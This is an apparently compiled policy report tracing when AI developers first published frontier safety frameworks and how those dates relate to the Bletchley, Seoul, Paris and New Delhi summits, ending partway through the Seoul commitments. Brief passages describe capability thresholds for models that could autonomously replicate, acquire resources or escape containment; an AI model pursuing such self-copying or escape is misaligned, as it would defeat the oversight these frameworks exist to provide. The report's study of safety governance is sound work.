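# When AI companies published their frontier safety frameworks, and what the dates of AI summits explain

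## What counts as a framework, a deadline and a publication date

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks cover models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that could automate AI research. The evaluation organisation METR (called ARC Evals until late 2023) introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025. Companies use different titles for these documents, including Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier AI Risk Assessment (the chip maker NVIDIA).

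Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international AI summits, and several companies published their first framework close to one of them. The summits may have prompted the companies to publish, but other explanations are possible. To weigh them, we need to know what governments had asked for by the day each company published.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a future model might be able to do. The developer tests its models against these descriptions, typically before release and sometimes during training. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others keep users from using the released model to cause harm. Under a halting condition, the developer promises to hold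 back the release or stop developing the model if the safeguards are not ready.

For example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

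Many frameworks lack some of these parts. METR compared the twelve documents on nine elements, including evaluation schedules and rules for updating the document. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight say when they would halt development. Six companies cover all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, covers four and has neither thresholds nor a halting condition.

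A publication date shows that a company published something, but it is little evidence of how much the company committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. On its scale, a company that combined the best current practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

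### The summits

The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in England. The British government wanted to discuss "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks*, 2023). Six months later, Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the dates of the third summit, in Paris, and Nadkarni's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (2026) gives those of the fourth, in New Delhi.

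| Summit | Dates | Host | What it asked of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Beforehand, an outline of their safety policies in nine areas; at the summit, access to models for testing before release |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | A pledge to publish a framework by the next summit |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | The frameworks due under the Seoul pledge |
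| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Voluntary commitments on usage data and on evaluation in many languages |

New Delhi differs from the other summits because neither of its two commitments called for a safety framework. One was to generate evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other concerned multilingual and contextual evaluations, according to Outlook Business's *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the agenda as moving away from AI safety and towards the spread and adoption of the technology. New Delhi is a useful comparison because more than 100 countries took part, yet no company was due to deliver a framework there.

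### Request, pledge and legal duty

A request is a government's invitation to publish something, which the company has not promised to accept. In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary asked several leading developers for their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", under which a company would say in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it slow down or pause. That came close to asking for a framework. When the companies answered, the government stressed in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that its paper of recommended practices was not policy "that must be enacted".

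A pledge is a company's public but not legally binding promise to publish a framework. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 (the Seoul commitments), which had sixteen signatories at first and twenty in the end. The commitments are voluntary, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), and no regulator can fine a signatory for missing the deadline. There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

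A legal duty is an obligation to publish that a court or regulator can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write a framework, comply with it and publish it conspicuously on their websites. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, considers too small to deter companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar duty.

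The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify, but it is closer to a duty to have a framework than a duty to publish one. Gallagher groups it with the two American laws, although companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories must show their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

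Whether a company published "before any mandate" depends on these distinctions. Suppose one of the original sixteen signatories published its first framework on Friday 7 February 2025. No law required it to, so in that sense it acted before any mandate, but it had promised in May 2024 to publish by Monday 10 February. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, came after a request and before the Seoul pledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers as having published frameworks voluntarily since 2023, which is correct if "voluntarily" means without a legal duty. But the word then covers both a company that acted unprompted and one that was keeping a promise.

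### When the Seoul pledge fell due

The Seoul commitments gave no calendar date for the deadline. Signatories committed to publishing "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", while the British press release referred to publication ahead of the summit. Since the summit ran over two days, the deadline could be read strictly as 9 February 2025 or leniently as 11 February. In this report, the Paris deadline is 10 February, the first day of the summit, and a framework published that day counts as on time.

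Signatories had to publish their frameworks by the deadline "unless they have already done so", as the UK government put it in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, so they could meet this part of the pledge without issuing anything new.

### Rules for dating

A framework's date is the day the public could first read it. The framework may take effect before or after that day. Anthropic commits to publishing changes to its policy before they take effect, whereas SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a framework after materially changing it. The day a company promised a framework does not count as its date either. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least twelve companies that had "published or announced" frameworks. That figure indicates interest in the idea, but it cannot show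 whether a particular framework was published before or after a summit.

Giving only the month is often too imprecise as well. Anthropic's first policy and the British request both date from September 2023, so the month alone doesn't show which came first.

First publications should be counted separately from revisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. If all nine were counted, Anthropic alone would have publications near many political events. Published summaries often mix the two. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes its twelve frameworks as following the Seoul summit, although Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions before it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies "published and updated" fuller frameworks as American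 and European compliance deadlines neared. All five had published a first version by the end of 2025, so these were revisions and additional documents.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is one such additional document. Anthropic wrote it to satisfy SB 53 and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has its own entry in this report and counts as neither a first publication nor a revision.

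Drafts and betas count as frameworks here, but are marked as such. OpenAI labelled its first version a beta. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, issued a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and a fuller version in August, so it met the Paris deadline only if the draft counts. Excluding drafts would require deciding how finished a document has to be, and several companies' final versions might fail that test too. The marks are based on labels from the time of publication, because these tend to disappear later. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, had "Beta" beside OpenAI's entry and "Draft" beside xAI's. A later version, from after the two companies had revised their texts, has neither note.

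### Nine, twelve or fourteen

METR's list covers safety frameworks "intended to evaluate and manage severe AI risks", a criterion that excluded documents from two signatories. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) has "AI Safety and Governance Framework" in its title and refers to the Seoul commitments. It describes existing principles, review bodies and tools, but contains no thresholds or halting conditions, and METR classes it as a summary of current practice. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page paper on AI that runs on consumer devices. It describes tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, but no threshold for severe risk.

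Excluding IBM and Samsung is reasonable, but the boundary is unclear. Cohere is on the list even though its framework has no thresholds or halting conditions, and in a footnote to *Common Elements* METR calls the IBM and Samsung papers "similar documents" that responded to Seoul. Under a strict definition, which requires thresholds, safeguards and at least one halting condition, nine companies qualified in December 2025. METR assessed the versions current at that time, so the count might be lower for the first versions. Twelve companies qualify under METR's criterion, and fourteen do if any document a signatory offered in response to Seoul counts.

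The same two papers affect how many signatories appear to have broken their promise. METR names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight of twenty. IBM and Samsung would account for the difference of two.

METR's count of twelve is the better base because METR states its criterion and names the cases it rejected. But excluding IBM and Samsung makes publication look less concentrated around the Paris summit, since IBM published on 7 February 2025 and Samsung dates its announcement to the same month.

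### Dates that remain uncertain

Samsung's paper carries no date. The best evidence of when it was published is Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, where the company connects the announcement of its framework with the Paris summit of February 2025. Samsung last updated that page in June 2026, so this is the company's own later account of whether it met the deadline. Samsung says there that it was fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the British government lists Samsung as a signatory to them.

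Web pages also change without notice. OODA Loop, in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, reported one such deletion, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed because it was monitoring the site. If a company replaces a framework PDF but keeps the same address, visitors find only the newest text. Government pages can be unclear for the same reason. The British table of company policies from 27 October 2023 has seven names, but the press release of the same day gives the number as six. The extra name is Inflection, and without a record of changes, readers can't tell from the page whether Inflection was late or the press office miscounted.

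A visible change log shows when a page was edited. The log on the official page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. An archived copy can show what a page said before an edit. AGORA's copy of the commitments, collected in September 2024, still lists the original sixteen signatories.

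A capture in a public web archive proves that a framework was online by that date. If an earlier capture of the same page lacks the framework, the company published it between the two captures. A company announcement can narrow this to a single day if it links to the framework. Samsung's own account dates its framework only to the month, February 2025.

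## Autumn 2023: Anthropic's policy, the British request and OpenAI's beta

Two companies published their first frameworks in 2023. Anthropic did so in September, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI in December, almost seven weeks after it. That autumn the British government also asked leading developers for their safety policies, and the answers appeared days before the summit. If the government asked before Anthropic published, even the earliest framework may have been a response to the request.

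| Date in 2023 | Event | Days from the summit's opening |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | 103 before |
| 4 September | Britain opens formal talks with developers about the summit | 58 before |
| September, day unknown | The Technology Secretary asks developers for their safety policies | 32 to 61 before |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 43 before |
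| 5 October | Anthropic answers the British request by letter | 27 before |
| 26 October | OpenAI promises a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" | 6 before |
| 27 October | Britain announces the companies' answers and publishes its own paper | 5 before |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | 0 |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a beta | 47 after |

### The White House commitments of July

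In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the Biden administration. As Rowe reported in *Biden on AI*, they agreed, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release and to share information about managing risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and to publish what their systems could and couldn't do. These promises concerned tests and disclosures for particular systems, and did not include publishing a framework.

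When Anthropic announced its policy in September, it promised not to deploy a model at its next level of capability if world-class testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find its flaws. A company that promises only to test a model hasn't committed to doing anything if the test goes badly.

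In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government also treated frameworks as separate from the commitments companies had made to the White House in July. It traced six of the document's nine areas of good practice to those commitments, but not responsible capability scaling, the area closest to a framework. A company could therefore have kept every commitment and still had no framework in September 2023.

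### Anthropic's policy of 19 September

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level describes what a model can do and sets out two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures protect against the model being stolen or escaping during internal use, and Anthropic must have them in place before it trains a model at that level. It must have deployment measures ready before it releases one.

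Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. By catastrophe it meant harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it achieved a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that test for early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. It left level 4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any level 3 model.

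The first version had thresholds, safeguards and a halting condition, so it qualifies as a framework even on the strict definition. The policy required little change from Anthropic at first, because the level 2 measures described the company's existing standards. Anthropic told customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude, but it expected the level 3 measures to become binding constraints in the next year or two.

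In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals (now METR) with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its policy. In the policy, Anthropic named both ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and described their framework as still in development. ARC Evals also advised on the commitments, and Anthropic consulted both ARC Evals and Christiano on the tests for autonomous replication.

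ARC had run such tests with OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) told the British government that ARC had early access to GPT-4 and examined whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources. ARC found early versions ineffective at this. Both companies that published frameworks in 2023 had therefore worked with the group where the idea began, which could explain why they were first, regardless of what the British government did.

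Anthropic also gave governments some credit, writing that its commitments were in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It did not mention a British request for safety policies in either the policy or the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic said it hoped to inspire policymakers and other companies, and that wide adoption of such policies might start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to solve safety problems. Those hopes gave it a reason to publish before a summit on AI safety, even if no official had asked it to. Anthropic knew when the summit would take place, because the British government had announced the dates on 4 September.

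Anthropic began drafting its policy before the British request of September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the summit that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch. One of his co-founders had spent half of their time on it for three months. The work began around mid-June if it ended with publication, or in early August if Amodei was counting back from the summit.

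### When the British government asked

The exact date of the request is unknown. The UK government wrote in its press release of 27 October that the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had made the request "last month". Google DeepMind (2023) also dated it to September and referred to questions in "your letter", so at least part of the request came in writing. Anthropic wrote in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had given the same answers in a letter of 5 October.

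On this evidence, Anthropic published between 11 days before the request and 18 days after it. The request is unlikely to have come before 4 September, because formal talks with developers only began that week. That still leaves more than two weeks in which Donelan could have asked before Anthropic published.

Donelan made a written statement to Parliament on the day Anthropic published its policy. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), she described the opening of talks on 4 September, the summit's objectives and the renaming of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit for assessing the risks of advanced models. She did not mention asking companies for their policies. This is only weak evidence that she had not yet asked, because a minister might wait to announce such a request until she knew that companies would answer.

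Anthropic's reply to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, leaves unclear whether the government prompted the company's policy. Anthropic begins by welcoming the government's advocacy of this approach, agrees that such a protocol is key to managing risk, and says that it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. The next sentence begins, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". If "this" refers to the government's advocacy, officials must have made their case to Anthropic before 19 September, in the request or in conversation. But "this" could equally refer to Anthropic's own wish that other developers adopt such policies, in which case the sentence is not evidence about the order of events.

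The second reading is more natural, because the wish comes immediately before "This" and matches the "race to the top" argument in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic also says in the reply that it was "unilaterally adopting" its commitments. Still, it was writing to a government that had just asked for its policies, and it had little reason to make clear that the government had played no part.

### Earlier contacts

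Officials and developers were in contact before 19 September. On 4 September the UK Government announced that the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, were beginning discussions with "some frontier AI organisations". One of the five objectives it published that day was to identify "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". The government said the objectives built on an initial round of consultation. The Taskforce, whose chair had taken up his post in late June, had also been forming partnerships with leading developers over the summer.

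Any of these contacts might have included a suggestion that companies publish their safety policies, but there is no record that one did. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its preparations dated 31 October, refers to extensive engagement with frontier AI companies but gives no dates or details of the discussions. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes talks with developers in September but doesn't mention the request.

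Influence may also have run the other way, from Anthropic and ARC to the government. In her statement of 19 September, Donelan named Christiano, whose framework Anthropic credited, as one of seven advisers on the Taskforce's advisory board. The government's term, "responsible capability scaling", is close to ARC Evals' "responsible scaling policy". In October the government wrote that several companies were already putting the approach into action, and that it had consulted companies and research institutes for its paper. Officials may therefore have put scaling first on their list because people at ARC or Anthropic had persuaded them of its merits. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, but the explanation fits the known dates at least as well as the idea that the government prompted Anthropic.

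Anthropic was almost certainly writing its policy before Donelan asked for one, but whether contact with officials affected when it published is an open question. The policy came out 43 days before the summit, which doesn't show that Anthropic published it before any government prompting.

### The answers of October

The request covered nine areas, according to the UK government:

1. responsible capability scaling
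2. model evaluations and red teaming
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including for model weights
5. a structure for reporting vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks posed by AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

Google DeepMind wrote that the government had asked about seven areas. The company may have grouped the questions differently, since it covered vulnerabilities and misuse under a single heading, or the government may have changed the list after sending its letter. We can't tell which without the letter.

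Only the first area corresponds to a safety framework. In its paper of 27 October, the government divided that area into seven practices, which include committing to specific safeguards at each risk threshold. It recommended thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A company could write at length about the other eight areas without setting any thresholds or committing to safeguards for them.

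In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers to the British request with the 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave two points for a practice the company met, one for a practice it might meet and none otherwise, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. The total scores are therefore a poor guide to which companies had a framework, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all scored at least 74% without one. The method was also a little hard on the companies, because they had answered a letter about nine areas but were graded against 42 practices that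 the government published on the same day as their answers.

Google DeepMind came closest of the others. It described a system in which it would assign each model to a risk category before training, based on projected performance. It would then check during training that the model did not exceed the projection, and apply the category's safeguards afterwards. An expert committee could later adjust the category. But Google DeepMind presented this as one approach it was exploring and did not commit to using it. It also gave no thresholds for the categories.

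Microsoft (2023) relied largely on OpenAI, whose models it deployed. For details of how OpenAI would manage risk during development, it referred the government to OpenAI's answer, which described a policy that did not yet exist. Microsoft did have one working arrangement, a Deployment Safety Board that it had set up with OpenAI in 2021. The two companies had defined capability thresholds above which the board reviewed a model before release, and GPT-4 had gone through this process. Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds or say what a model had to show to pass. OpenAI noted in its own answer that the board dealt with deployment rather than with whether to train a model.

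The distinction affects any count of publications around Bletchley. None of the six companies that answered in October published its first framework that week. Anthropic already had one, and the other five described their existing practices and, in some cases, their plans. Counting all six answers as frameworks would produce a cluster within a week of the summit as striking as anything that followed in Paris. The summit clearly affected when companies published something. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), for example, is a blog post of 27 October whose subtitle describes it as an update ahead of the summit. But the only new development on frameworks that week was OpenAI's promise of one.

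The seven companies that answered were the same seven that had made the White House commitments in July. The October press release had left out Inflection, but the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November by the minister Paul Scully, lists it with the other six. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also found six answers to review, which suggests that Inflection published late, although they may have taken their list from the press release. Britain was asking for more detail from companies that had already shown they were willing to make voluntary promises, and six of its nine questions covered topics on which they had made them.

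The companies were responding to the September request, although Scully described them as responding to the government's paper. The paper and the companies' answers appeared on the same day, and Anthropic had sent its answers to the government three weeks earlier.

### What the summit added

Companies did not promise at the summit to meet the request. Their main agreement there was about testing new models, which is the subject of the chair's statement of 2 November, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Scully told Parliament that the policies published in October would encourage all frontier developers to consider publishing and developing such policies further, but he reported no commitment by any company to do so and set no date.

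Mistral AI and xAI attended the session on testing but were not among the seven companies that had answered the request. By the end of the Bletchley summit, neither had published a safety policy for the occasion or promised one.

### OpenAI's promise and its beta

On 26 October, as part of its preparations for the summit, OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. It promised that the team would also develop and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", covering how OpenAI would evaluate dangerous capabilities, what protective actions it would take and who would oversee these decisions. OpenAI described the progress it was reporting as part of its "contributions to the Summit", and in the same passage recalled its July commitments.

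OpenAI promised to develop the policy but gave no date for it and did not explicitly commit to publishing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that OpenAI had also not yet clarified whether the policy would contain thresholds set in advance, additional safeguards at each threshold or preparations to pause.

The policy also changed its name. The copy of OpenAI's answer to the British government in the AGORA database is dated 26 October but refers throughout to a "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI must have reworded the answer later, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote the older name from it. A reader who saw only the AGORA copy would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had settled on the final name before the summit. In the reworded text, OpenAI also explains that it avoided the term "Responsible Scaling Policy" because better algorithms can dramatically increase a model's capabilities without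 much increase in scale. OpenAI was evidently comparing its approach with the one ARC Evals and Anthropic had put forward.

On 18 December, 53 days after the promise, OpenAI (2023) published the Preparedness Framework as a beta. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. These rules supplied the thresholds and the condition for halting development that had been missing in October.

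In the introduction, OpenAI called the framework "one more way" of meeting its July commitments. It also acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Anthropic was the only one of the six companies in the October review that had published such a policy, so OpenAI very probably had Anthropic in mind. The acknowledgement somewhat supports Anthropic's 2026 claim that it had influenced other companies. But OpenAI could have thought well of Anthropic's policy and still have written its own for other reasons.

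The introduction does not mention the British request or the summit. OpenAI had offered the planned policy to the summit in October. In December it presented the finished policy as fulfilling promises to the White House, although those promises had not included a framework. Both descriptions may be sincere, but they suggest that companies link the same work to whichever government initiative is convenient, and that such links are weak evidence of why the work was done.

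### Whether the board crisis delayed the beta

In November, between OpenAI's promise and the beta, the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned to the post. These events may have delayed the beta, but this is conjecture. OpenAI had not announced a target date, and Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, a report on the launch, does not mention a delay.

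The amount of work involved may be enough to explain why 53 days passed between OpenAI's announcement of its new Preparedness team and the publication of its framework. According to Axios, the team still had only four members in December, including Madry, and the framework ran to 27 pages. Anthropic's leaders had worked on their policy for about three months, so 53 days is fairly quick by comparison, although OpenAI may have started drafting before October.

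The crisis might have affected the beta's contents. Axios reported that OpenAI was trying to improve its governance after Altman's firing and return, and that under the framework the board could overrule the chief executive's decisions on risk. But OpenAI had already said in October that the policy would establish a governance structure, and without an earlier draft there is no way to tell what changed.

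### What "before any mandate" leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their frameworks before they had any legal duty to do so, and neither had pledged to governments that it would. The July commitments did not include a promise to publish one. The British government expressly declined to mandate any of the practices in its paper, and the summit ended without a pledge on frameworks. The closest thing to a pledge was OpenAI's announcement of 26 October, but OpenAI chose the terms itself and set no deadline.

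The phrase leaves out the British government's request for OpenAI's policy on scaling. OpenAI published its beta about three months after that request, and after telling the government that a policy was on the way. No one compelled OpenAI to publish, but it did not act unprompted either. "Unprompted" may well be right for Anthropic, and the drafting time supports that description, but a firm conclusion would require the date of Donelan's request, which is missing.

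The request had little effect by itself, however. All seven companies that answered had been asked about responsible capability scaling, but five of them had not published a framework by the end of 2023. Anthropic had a framework that it had begun before the request, and OpenAI had a beta.

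## May 2024: Google DeepMind's framework and the pledge that set a deadline

Google DeepMind was one of the five companies that answered the British request in 2023 without having a framework. It published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. At the summit, Google and fifteen other companies pledged to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France. This was the first deadline that companies had agreed with governments for publishing frameworks.

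| Date | Event | Days before the Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 269 |
| 21 May | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments | 265 |
| 17 June | NAVER publishes its AI Safety Framework | 238 |
| July, day unknown | Magic publishes its AGI Readiness Policy | 194 to 224 |
| 15 October | Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy | 118 |
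| 26 November | A French note to EU governments gives the summit's exact dates | 76 |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris deadline | 0 |

### What Google DeepMind published

The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google DeepMind works out how a model could cause severe harm in a field, then identifies the least capability the model would need to play a part in causing that harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) listed four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For example, a model reaches one of the biosecurity levels if it can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

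Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" to alert it before a model reached a level. It would repeat them after every six-fold increase in the computing power used in training and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If a model set off the warning, the company would draw up a plan to protect the weights from theft and prevent misuse.

In October 2023 Google DeepMind had told the British government that it was exploring a similar system, in which it would assign each model to a risk category and apply that category's safeguards. The May framework added the capability thresholds that the October answer had lacked, but it no longer tied safeguards to them. It described levels of protection separately, and Google DeepMind put off matching them to the thresholds until it understood the risks better.

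Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully implemented by early 2025. They said it followed the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the term the British government had used in its request. They did not mention the Seoul summit.

The November 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements* treated Google DeepMind's document as one of three detailed frameworks with conditions for halting development and deployment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been reviewing developers' safety policies, was less impressed, noting that the document used the word "aim" a lot and never used "commit". Both readings can be right, because a company can describe when it would stop without promising to do so. The document therefore counts as a framework even on the strict definition, though a weakly worded one.

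### Whether Google DeepMind rushed it out for Seoul

On 20 May, the day before the summit, Google DeepMind's head of governance, Lue (2024), linked the framework to the summit in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, writing that the world needed shared frameworks for managing risk and that the company had introduced its own "to contribute to these discussions". Albergotti (2024) had already reported on 17 May, in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul.

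The timing is also unlikely to be a coincidence. There were 200 days between the end of the Bletchley summit and the start of the Seoul one, so a company choosing one of them at random would have had a 2% chance of picking one of the last four. The four-day window is somewhat arbitrary, since publication a week before the summit or during it would have looked just as suggestive, but the chance stays below 5% even if the window includes the whole preceding week and both summit days.

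Still, a company that times publication to a summit may not have rushed. It might equally have finished the document early and held it until officials and journalists were paying attention. Either way, it would publish in the same week, so we have to look for signs of haste in the document itself.

Stein-Perlman guessed that Google DeepMind might have rushed the document to get something out before Seoul, and added that he had heard the safety team had better and more detailed plans. He had some grounds for suspicion. The document was only six pages long, one sentence about alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" did not parse, and it didn't specify whether "deployment" included use inside the company. Clarifying that last point had been at the top of the list of advice on such policies that he sent a senior Google DeepMind employee two weeks earlier.

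A senior employee replied to several of his criticisms, apologising for poor wording in the passage on how often the company would repeat its tests and explaining that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated. One would expect slips like these in a text finished in a hurry, but they also appear in documents that took months.

The reply weakens the conjecture about the missing commitments. The employee wrote that Google DeepMind preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix problems because the science was at an early stage. The employee was glad that Google's leaders thought carefully about which commitments they were willing to make. If the company left out firm promises on purpose, a few more weeks would not have produced a firmer document. The employee did not respond to the suggestion about Seoul, which is little evidence either way.

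The framework also built on earlier work. According to Albergotti, Google DeepMind had been developing early-warning systems for more than a year. It had published a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities two months before the framework, and had reported results from such tests on its Gemini 1.5 model. Other companies' first versions had gaps too, even without a summit only days away. Anthropic left its level 4 undefined in September 2023, and OpenAI called its December document a beta.

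The implementation date is consistent with either explanation. Google published the framework more than seven months before it expected to have it fully working, so it may have timed publication to the summit. But the gap could just as well be the trial period that the employee described. Google may also have chosen "early 2025" in anticipation of the Paris summit, which was due then. It may have known about the coming pledge when it wrote its announcement, since sixteen companies are unlikely to have settled a joint text on the morning they signed it. However, "early 2025" is also an ordinary target for a project of this length, so the match is only weak evidence of anticipation.

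Albergotti noted another possible source of pressure, a California bill that would have required companies to evaluate the dangers of models before training them. This framework was the first he had seen that might make compliance possible. The bill could help explain why Google DeepMind wanted a framework that spring, but not why the company published it on the Friday before the Seoul summit.

Most likely, Google DeepMind was already working towards a framework and the summit determined which week it was published. We have little evidence that the company rushed. Without dated drafts, we can't tell whether the summit brought publication forward or delayed it, or by how much.

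Google DeepMind also had no deadline to meet in May. If it had waited, the Seoul pledge would have given it until February 2025, but it would have been one of fourteen signatories at the summit that still had to publish a framework. Publishing before the summit meant it could attend as one of the three that already had one.

### What the sixteen companies promised

All seven companies that had answered the British request signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, NAVER, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Most of these nine are based outside the United States, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list.

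In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies undertake to develop their models responsibly and to demonstrate how they have done so by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks". The text goes into some detail about what they must do:

- **Assessment:** A signatory assesses the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It considers how people might misuse a model and how well its safeguards work.
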